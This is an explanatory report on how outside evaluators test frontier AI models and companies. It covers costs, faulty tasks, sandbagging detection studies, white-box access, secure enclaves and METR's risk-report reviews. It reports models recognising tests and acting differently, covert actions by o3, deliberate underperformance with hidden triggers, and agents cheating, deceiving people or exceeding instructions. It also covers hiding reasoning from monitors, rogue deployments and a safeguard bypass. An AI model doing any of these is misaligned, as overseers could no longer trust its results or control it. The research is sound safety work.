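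Evaluators can expand this kind of testing by buying more tokens, but they also need skilled people. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found one method that bypassed them on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then built custom software that kept the method working across exchanges. A larger automated run of simple prompts might have missed the method.

### Faulty tasks

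Some tasks in any large suite are defective. OpenAI lists wrong reference answers, missing files, unreliable services and scoring rules that require details missing from the instructions. These defects make a model look weaker than it is. Other faults, such as a copy of the solution left in the project's history, make it look stronger.

Faulty tasks are hard to notice when scores are low. Suppose that ten tasks in a suite of 100 are impossible. While the best model solves only 30, evaluators have little reason to suspect those ten, because they look like the other tasks it fails. Once models solve all the sound tasks, their scores stop at 90 and appear to show a remaining weakness. Impossible tasks also limit claims of high reliability. If they make up 2 per cent of a suite, even a perfect model can score at most 98 per cent.

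METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its original suite and changed another 53, which together make up 40 per cent of the suite. Not all of these tasks were broken, since for 13 of them METR revised only the human completion time. But METR said it generally removed or changed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or they were easy to cheat on. METR had built this suite carefully and used it for its best-known results, so suites that no one has audited are unlikely to be in better condition.

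### What longer tasks cost

The cost of measuring human times is easy to work out:

tasks × attempts per task × hours per attempt × hourly wage

As an illustration, suppose that an evaluator wants 30 new tasks and has three people attempt each one. At $150 an hour, the wage METR assumed for the speedrun, the bill depends on the length of the tasks:

| Length of each task | Total working time | Cost | One attempt at 40 hours a week |
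|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1,440 hours | $216,000 | Two days |
| 160 hours | 14,400 hours | $2.16 million | Four weeks |

If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, and so does the cost of timing tasks of matching length. An evaluator that needed 16-hour tasks would need 160-hour tasks about 13 months later. If horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated earlier, the cost would grow just over threefold in a year.

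These figures leave out the work of designing tasks and checking results. They are also based on everyone finishing. METR averages only the successful attempts, and people probably fail more often on longer tasks, so it might need more than three attempts at each of those.

A government or a well-funded nonprofit could afford $2 million, but the time required is a harder problem. Fifteen contractors working full-time would need about 24 weeks to make all 90 attempts at 160-hour tasks, and by then horizons would have grown about 2.6 times. Hiring 90 people would cut this to four weeks, but the tasks need experts, and nobody can be timed twice on the same task because the second attempt would be much easier.

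Running the models is also expensive. If each of the 30 tasks needed six runs at $10,000 each, the most METR allowed in the speedrun, testing one model would cost $1.8 million.

Harder security tests can be expensive to build. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, 30 flaws would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. He would also be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Once a flaw becomes public, later models may learn about it in training, so the test would need new ones.

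One frontier developer told Canal not to worry, because the developer's model could search the open internet for new flaws by itself. That would be cheaper, but it would turn the test into a search for weaknesses in software that other people use.

### Ruling out rare failures

Capability tests measure success, but many safety questions concern rare failures. For instance, an evaluator may want to know that a model almost never disables the software that monitors it. If the model does this with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so if n trials produce no failures, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

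An evaluator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the evaluator needs about 4,700 in total. Running that many short conversations is cheap, but 3,000 long agent tasks at $10,000 each would cost $30 million. Even if none of them failed, the result would be consistent with up to 100 failures a day at a company whose agents run 100,000 sessions a day.

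The rule also requires trials to be independent, and they often are not. Suppose an evaluator runs ten scenarios 300 times each and sees no failures. If the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the evaluator has closer to ten independent trials than 3,000, and can rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent. Repeating the same ten scenarios more times would hardly lower that figure.

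Independent trials can also mislead if they differ from real use. Attackers search for prompts that make the model fail rather than picking them at random, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The formula doesn't correct for either problem.

### Which procedures can grow

Evaluators can scale up several procedures with more money and staff. They can run existing suites on more models, since a suite that tops out at 16 hours still works for models some way behind the leaders. They can also pay for bigger token budgets and run thousands of short trials to look for failures that are uncommon but not extremely rare. Shared software makes this easier. METR replaced its own test-running software with UK AISI's open-source Inspect, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the release of Hawk, its platform for very large-scale evaluations.

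Automatic scoring still works for some very long tasks. In METR and Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, agents recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. Current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Automatic scoring works here because the results are easy to check, which is true of few jobs of that length.

Tests of biological risk need a different design. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed the tests that eight developers were reporting in 2025. Models had quickly reached the ceiling on most of the publicly described multiple-choice tests. The authors thought a poor score was a good sign that a model added little risk. They found a high score ambiguous, because answering questions about a virus is very different from growing one in a laboratory. Harder questions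 would have the same limitation.

Physical uplift studies, in which people try laboratory work with and without an AI model's help, might settle more. Epoch AI suggested running them at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, since they may cost too much to repeat for each release. Several models could therefore come out between studies. A study may also exaggerate the danger if it provides equipment that a terrorist would struggle to get, or underestimate it if the participants have less time and motivation than a real attacker.

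For AI research and office work, records of real use could replace some tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued in November 2026 that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. By his account, the length of task that models could complete with 80 per cent success in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. METR itself has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it.

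Records of use have their own bias. Employees may give the model only tasks they expect it to manage, which would make the records poor evidence of what it could do on harder ones. The records also belong to the developer, so outsiders cannot check Naam's figures without access to them.

Experts can judge work that no program can score, as METR did when it marked evaluations designed by AI. But this takes a lot of skilled time, and another group of experts might mark the same work differently. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests but told MIT Technology Review that much more work was needed.

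For a study published in November 2026, several METR staff spent months investigating AI research at Anthropic, with deep access to the company. The study did not rely on any one of these designs. That September, Anthropic had said in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

METR's study estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. The blogger Zvi reports these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). This does not flatly contradict the earlier finding, because AI did not cause all of the increase and METR's later study included newer internal models. But giving Claude Opus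 5.5 more tasks would not have let METR include unreleased models or compare Anthropic's progress over time. The deeper access came with redactions. Anthropic withheld the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, so outsiders cannot judge that part of the argument.

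## Experiments on models that recognise tests, and ways to give access to model internals

If a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, adding more tasks or a bigger budget cannot make the results reliable. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It matters most when evaluators rely on good behaviour as evidence, or when the model has a reason to do badly on purpose. Experiments on these problems have mostly required more than ordinary access to the model, and they have become a central argument for giving outsiders access to its internals.

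### How often models recognise tests

Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's reasoning text and counting how often it speculates about being in a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. A version from early in training may therefore be a poor guide to how the finished model will treat the same test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper produced with the auditing institute AVERI, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark have all voiced suspicions that they were being tested.

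How often a model shows signs of suspicion depends on the test as well as the model. In Apollo's sandbagging test, for instance, GPT-5.5 showed signs of suspicion only when the test implied that high scores would have bad consequences. Comparing two models' rates makes sense only if both faced the same scenarios.

Reading the text also misses whatever the model does not write down. Anthropic looked for unwritten awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos Preview by examining its activations, the numbers a model computes while producing a response. It used contrasting sets of prompts to derive probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a particular pattern in the activations. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent and written awareness at only 0.8 per cent. Another Anthropic tool, which describes activations in words, showed signs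 of awareness 16 per cent of the time when the model had written nothing about it.

These figures depend on the accuracy of the tools that produced them. If a probe wrongly flagged 5 per cent of ordinary samples, for example, most of a 6.5 per cent rate would be false positives.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Apollo and OpenAI tested whether o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, acts differently when its reasoning mentions being in a test. They edited its reasoning text partway through a task and measured how often it then took covert actions, which roughly means hiding or distorting something its users would want to know. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages.

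If the edited version shows how o3 behaves when it suspects nothing, an evaluator who reported the original 13.2 per cent would have understated the problem by almost half. But the two starting rates differ considerably, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The model also did not produce the edited reasoning itself, and cutting any passage might change what follows. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare these results with results from edits unrelated to testing.

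In experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers used a technique called steering to suppress the internal representations associated with being in a test, so the experiments did not depend on the text. Apollo Research reports that this led to "some increase in certain forms of misaligned behavior", but does not give its size. Steering can also disturb other things the model is doing, so readers of such a result need to know what happens when researchers steer equally hard in an unrelated direction.

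The Anthropic work supports the same conclusion as the o3 experiment, using a different method and another company's models. An outsider with black-box access could not have run either experiment, since the o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning and the Anthropic work required altering the model's activations.

### UK AISI's blind study of sandbagging

It is hard to measure how well evaluators detect sandbagging in real models, because nobody knows for certain which models do it. UK AISI therefore worked with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic to create models for which the answer was known. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the study's final game, in which a red team of three or four people prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A blue team of the same size had to find those two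 without knowing how the red team had trained any of the five.

Each sandbagging model had a hidden trigger that restored its full ability, which proved that the ability was there. The trigger had to raise the model's score by at least ten percentage points on at least one test. The three honest models could score no more than five points below the models they came from, but the red team could give them odd habits to make them look suspicious. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging, and no more than 50 per cent confident that each honest model was. It also had to present its evidence clearly enough to satisfy a referee.

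The blue team lost, classifying only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 worked examples. The training exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but the team still got three of the five wrong.

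Black-box methods did worst. They had mostly worked on easier models in a trial game, but failed once the red team tried hard to mislead the blue team. Probes did better, and correctly identified one sandbagger across many tests. But the honest models' odd habits also triggered the probes, and the blue team struggled to calibrate or explain the results.

Training was the most effective method. A single correct example of the test task restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but examples from other tasks did not. Honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

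A capability evaluation may not need to establish why a model scored low. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do could train it on one example and report the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now. The evaluator needs permission to train the model and a correct answer to train it on, which is difficult to supply for tasks at the limit of human expertise. This method does not help with alignment assessment, because training a model to behave well in a test does not show how it would have behaved without that training.

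The study is too small to give reliable error rates. It had one blue team and ten models across its two games, and both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. At 95 per cent confidence, three false accusations out of three are consistent with any false-alarm rate above about 37 per cent.

The red team's approach was also closer to what a dishonest developer would do than to how sandbagging might arise by accident in ordinary training. A model that learned to sandbag by accident might reveal its plan in its reasoning text, which would make it easier to catch. It might also resist retraining. Several other techniques looked promising when the researchers tried them after the game, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging.

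### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. It therefore wants outside evaluators to receive:

- the raw reasoning text and versions of the model with fewer safeguards;
- permission to train the model further;
- the model's activations;
- any steering controls that the developer built to reduce evaluation awareness in its own tests.

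Apollo also proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments developers can use to show how they will meet the EU's AI Act, provides some precedent. According to Apollo, the code defines adequate access for in-house evaluators to include reasoning text and activations, as appropriate.

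Apollo has a stake in this, since it would be among the evaluators to benefit. But the case for equal access is strong even if white-box methods are imperfect, because when a company supports a safety claim with probes or steering, an outsider needs similar access to check it.

Assuming that test awareness always distorts black-box results goes beyond the evidence, but it is a sensible precaution in alignment assessments, where the o3 result shows how misleading a good score can be. The assumption is less convincing for capability evaluations, unless there is reason to suspect sandbagging.

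Apollo also claims that training is less able to suppress signals in a model's activations than in its written output. UK AISI's study supports this only in part, because probes beat transcript reading but the red team could still confuse the probes. An evaluator who gets white-box access for a few days, with no time to check the probes on known cases, could end up with a false alarm instead of a false all-clear.

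Written reasoning may also become less informative if models stop writing down their suspicions that they are being tested. A falling rate of written awareness could then mean either that models have fewer suspicions or that they no longer mention them. The o3 method would also become much less useful, because removing a passage from the reasoning changes little if the passage was not causing the behaviour.

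That would make activations more important but harder to interpret, because reasoning text is one of the few things evaluators can check a probe's output against. So evaluators have good reason to test their probes while the text is still informative.

### What each level of access provides

Not every evaluation needs everything on Apollo's list. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, for evaluators testing a model for dangerous capabilities. The similarly named AI Assurance Levels instead describe how much confidence an audit of a company can give.

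| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including reasoning text, earlier checkpoints, versions without trained refusals, and filters the evaluator can switch off | Main topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal test results, and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
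| AL2 | Everything in AL1, plus further training, control over how the model selects words, token probabilities, and the filters' responses | Also the model's tools and settings, and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Everything in AL2, plus activations, gradients (which show how small internal changes would affect the output), custom training objectives, and full access to the filters | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, and staff access rules | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, when the release decision depends on the results |

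Deeper access is expected to reduce false negatives, which are dangerous abilities that evaluators miss. With AL1, evaluators can avoid mistaking a refusal for an inability, but will probably find only obvious problems. AL2 lets them train the model to bring out abilities that prompts do not reveal. AL3 also lets them search the model's internals for behaviour that never appeared in its outputs.

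Token probabilities, which AL2 includes, can save a great deal of sampling. Suppose that a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator would need about 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once. With token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the probability of the next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This takes one pass through the model instead of thousands, but it works only for wordings the evaluator thinks to check. A model could express the same dangerous idea in many ways.

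Access can also reduce false positives, where evaluators overestimate a model's danger. Charnock and colleagues attribute this largely to evaluators having more time to repeat tests and more context to interpret the results. But UK AISI's experience with probes suggests that access to internals could also introduce false positives until evaluators have better ways to check the methods.

The paper matches the three levels to standards in the EU code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. It treats AL1 as the minimum the code requires, but notes that other readings are possible. METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 were too short to meet AL1.

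In their view, AL2 is "clearly within reach" because it is unlikely to create significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. Companies have already allowed further training, provided token probabilities and given control over sampling in various cases. AL2 would also permit the method that worked best in UK AISI's study, so evaluators worried about hidden capabilities could get much of what they need without reading activations. Steering experiments like Anthropic's would require AL3.

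White-box access is much less tested in practice. According to a January 2026 paper, outside evaluators had not yet piloted it on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Evidence for its benefits came from models with public weights.

### How secure access could work

Companies' main objection is that deeper access could expose their secrets. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and access to activations and gradients increases the risk. Evaluators also have secrets to protect. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Leaked questions can inflate a model's score and may also make the test easier for the model to recognise. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), current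 methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) treats access to model internals as a problem of controlling information in both directions. Each side must keep its inputs private, the results must not reveal too much, both sides need proof of what ran, and someone has to govern the whole flow. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, describes an architecture that combines confidential computing with a special interface for evaluators and controls on what leaves the system.

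Steps 1 to 5 below follow the procedure Trask and colleagues describe. Steps 6 and 7 show how the ICML design could extend that procedure to a model's internals.

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares the test questions and the scoring code.
2. One of them rents a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which the hardware encrypts data in memory. Even the cloud company that owns the machine should be unable to read it.
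3. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of its software, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. Each side compares this with the fingerprint it expects and sends nothing if they differ.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It can keep sensitive parts hidden if the system confirms that those parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
5. Both sides upload their material through encrypted connections, and the evaluation runs only after both have approved it.
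6. For white-box work, the evaluator requests particular signals through a standard interface, which does not reveal the raw weights.
7. Controls on outgoing data limit how much the evaluator can extract, so that nobody can gradually reconstruct the model from the results.

The limits in step 7 are a compromise between protecting the model and letting evaluators investigate it. For a model with 80 layers and 8,000 activations per layer for each token, a test of 100,000 tokens would produce 64 billion numbers, about as many as a large model has weights. A probe inside the enclave could instead return a single score for each answer. That would reveal much less about the model, but an evaluator who received a strange score could not inspect the raw activations to find out why. UK AISI's blue team found its probes hard to trust even without this restriction.

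### What engineers have built and measured

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what companies and evaluators use. Early work was modest. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and UK AISI used GPT-2, a small public model, with a public biology dataset. The evaluation took less than two hours once the model and dataset were in the enclave, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

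In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell doubted that enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, largely answered that doubt in 2026 by using an enclave to read activations from GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the enclave slowed this work by 33.4 per cent and ordinary use of the same model by 6.7 per cent.

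The difference comes mainly from how the software collects activations. A graphics chip normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token. To copy out the activations, the software has to turn off this replay and send the instructions one by one. Each exchange between the main processor and the graphics chip is encrypted, so the extra traffic adds significant overhead.

The percentages also leave out part of the total slowdown, because they compare the same slow method inside and outside an enclave. On another model in the test, an ordinary run took 0.445 seconds. A run with activation reading took 1.567 seconds outside the enclave and 2.168 seconds inside it, which is almost five times as long as the ordinary run. Most of the added time came from the activation reading.

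A one-third overhead would add little time to short tests. *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces the same activation-reading software, lists a full evaluation of the similar-sized GLM 5 at under six minutes, so the overhead would add about two minutes. It would matter more for long agent tasks that already cost thousands of dollars per run. The software also supports only a small subset of the techniques researchers use to study model internals.

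In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced Google DeepMind's pilot in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are private, on unpublished prompts inside an enclave. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and its own staff judged the answers. The arrangement kept the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5 per cent, but this figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chip, not from the pilot.

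Each of the 2026 tests left out something that white-box oversight of a frontier developer would need. The Gemini evaluators saw only the model's outputs, and Pour Demain did not have to protect a developer's secret weights. The evidence also comes from people with an interest in the technology. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote about the GLM test for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave platform, and *Double Blind Evals* has many co-authors who work for Google. Alejandro Tlaie of Pour Demain worked on the GLM test and co-wrote the 2025 framework and the paper on access levels.

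### What evaluators would still take on trust

An enclave should protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against them. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model, provided the cloud service, and signed and verified the report on what software was running. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code that ran the model, because some of it was proprietary. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code. Someone who distrusted Google would therefore get weaker protection than the full design is meant to provide.

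Experts disagree about how ready the hardware is. The ICML paper calls the underlying confidential-computing technology "production-ready". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well the technology resists determined attackers, estimates that secure evaluations are one to four years away, and suggests that they may need new chips. The difference may be partly due to who the attacker is, since protection that satisfies two companies with a contract might not satisfy rival governments.

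The enclave can prove which weights it ran, but not that the company gives the same weights to its customers or staff. *Attestable Audits* (2025) partly addresses this with a prototype that publishes signed test results in a public registry, where users could check them against the service they are using. This would not help with internal models that the company never submitted for testing.

Human work may limit these systems more than computing power does. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Approving a fixed set of test questions is fairly simple, but white-box researchers improvise more. UK AISI's blue team spent up to 240 person-hours on its final game, trying one method after another. If the developer had to approve every new piece of code, the evaluator would lose time and might reveal what it was looking for.

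A standard interface could ease this problem by letting evaluators combine approved signals without asking permission each time. Nobody has yet validated the ICML paper's version in practice. The paper proposes a pilot facility, limited to a few safety-critical claims, to test it.

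## Outside reviews of whole companies and of their risk reports

Even full access to a model's internals would not show an evaluator how the developer's staff use the model or whether anyone would notice it misbehaving. In 2026 METR carried out the company-wide assessment it had planned the year before, which covered a fixed period rather than being tied to a model release. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models.

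### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results. The assessment covered the month from 16 February to 16 March and had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning text.
2. Each company gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly it was making progress.
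3. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish.
5. METR wrote a public report covering all four. It sent them a draft a week ahead as a courtesy, made minor edits in response to comments, and published on 19 May.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, a right that OpenAI had held over METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

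METR did not try to judge every danger at these companies. It asked whether AI agents working inside them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence much as a detective would:

| Question | Evidence from tests and public sources | Evidence from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Means:** what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, including an attempt to hack METR's own infrastructure | How staff used agents |
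| **Motive:** would they try to cause harm? | Cheating in METR's tests, and incidents described in system cards | Incidents reported privately, training methods, and the companies' own red teaming |
| **Opportunity:** could an attempt succeed? | Performance without written reasoning, and a METR researcher's attacks on Anthropic's monitors | Model architecture, monitoring arrangements, and statements about training |

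METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down.

METR could measure the agents' means fairly directly. The agents completed some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but did much worse on tasks that required strategy, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

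METR drew its evidence on motive mostly from real incidents because it put little weight on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or appear to finish. It knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Using real incidents reduces the problem of models recognising tests, but METR could count only the incidents that someone had noticed and reported.

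The evidence on opportunity relied most on trust. METR thought monitoring was likely to work because each company's best model had to write out any long chain of reasoning. This judgment depended partly on what the companies told METR about the models' architecture and on their statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. If a company had misdescribed its model, its monitors could have been weaker than METR believed.

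METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and a developer could have gamed the review in several ways. Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved its non-public information for publication, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. A company with bad results would have had the strongest reason to leave. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the removed information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

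METR also admitted that its need to stay on good terms with the companies affected its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which makes the report less useful to a regulator who wants to know whose monitoring is weakest.

### The first reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

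Reviewers of a risk report check the developer's argument for missing steps, weak evidence and doubtful assumptions, whereas independent testers examine the model itself and produce new evidence.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first report of this kind, as practice for possible future duties under its own policy. They considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and rated the risk very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist of assumptions like the one OpenAI had completed.

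The checklist uncovered a mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Testing the finished model would probably not have revealed the mistake.

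METR agreed that the risk was low but thought some of Anthropic's reasoning was overconfident. In its view, a model could learn to hide simple misaligned reasoning, or to recognise a test, without writing anything down. Anthropic's redactions were small and covered matters such as training methods and data filtering, and METR found them justified. Anthropic addressed many of METR's criticisms before publication. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues, and the final version listed 12, some of them new.

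Verification was much more limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but it had interviewed only one by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on a company of that size. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates helped to support the claim that the model was not dramatically more capable than its predecessors.

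The disagreements were sharper in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw all five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment.

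METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios in that assessment and knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In its own time-horizon tests, METR had found 19 cheating runs by Opus 4.6 and five by its predecessor, though it had used different software and detection methods. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100 per cent of activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10 per cent.

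METR added that it was more confident in its agreement because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

Outside evidence mattered even more two months later, in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress to a dangerous degree well before research was fully automated, for instance if it did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction.

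METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own test results and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important scientific field.

When a model is still internal to a company, reviewers cannot rely on experience from public use, so they need either much more of the company's data or independent tests.

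### What staff surveys can show

Anthropic's case in the automated-research report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had already reached the ceiling on most of its autonomy tests. It asked them whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its software and tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

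In March, METR thought all five survey respondents had changed their answers, and worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. For the May review, Anthropic gave METR the list of questions and more detail about the follow-up. The May review found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR said the published summary was inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. The first review had covered the same survey but missed this, so a second review with better documents was worthwhile.

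The answer options were also a problem. The lowest was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, they could have believed the chance was 1 per cent or 49 per cent. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option for chances below 1 per cent.

METR ran its own, much larger survey between February and April 2026. It asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how they use AI tools at work, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* on backlist, an archive of METR's posts. The larger sample reduces random error. If none of 16 randomly chosen people holds a particular opinion, up to 17 per cent of the wider group could still hold it, at 95 per cent confidence. With 349 people, the limit falls below 1 per cent.

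But a larger sample does not correct a mistake that most respondents share. METR's randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had already made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately. People can report fairly reliably which tools they use, but they have to guess how long the work would have taken without those tools.

Anthropic's staff answered a similar question that autumn. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The two figures measure different things, since research also has to wait for computing power and other people's work, but the gap between them still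 shows that the employees' figure would be a misleading estimate of how much faster the company was progressing.

### The autumn reviews and the price of access

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered both released and unreleased models. The company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance structure, had the authority to request an outside review of the report, but Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. METR later reviewed two sections, with very different access for each.

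Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. A reviewer who sees only the report can find a gap in its argument, but is unlikely to discover that one of the company's factual statements is wrong.

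The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out of an investigation of AI research at the company, for which METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing employees. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

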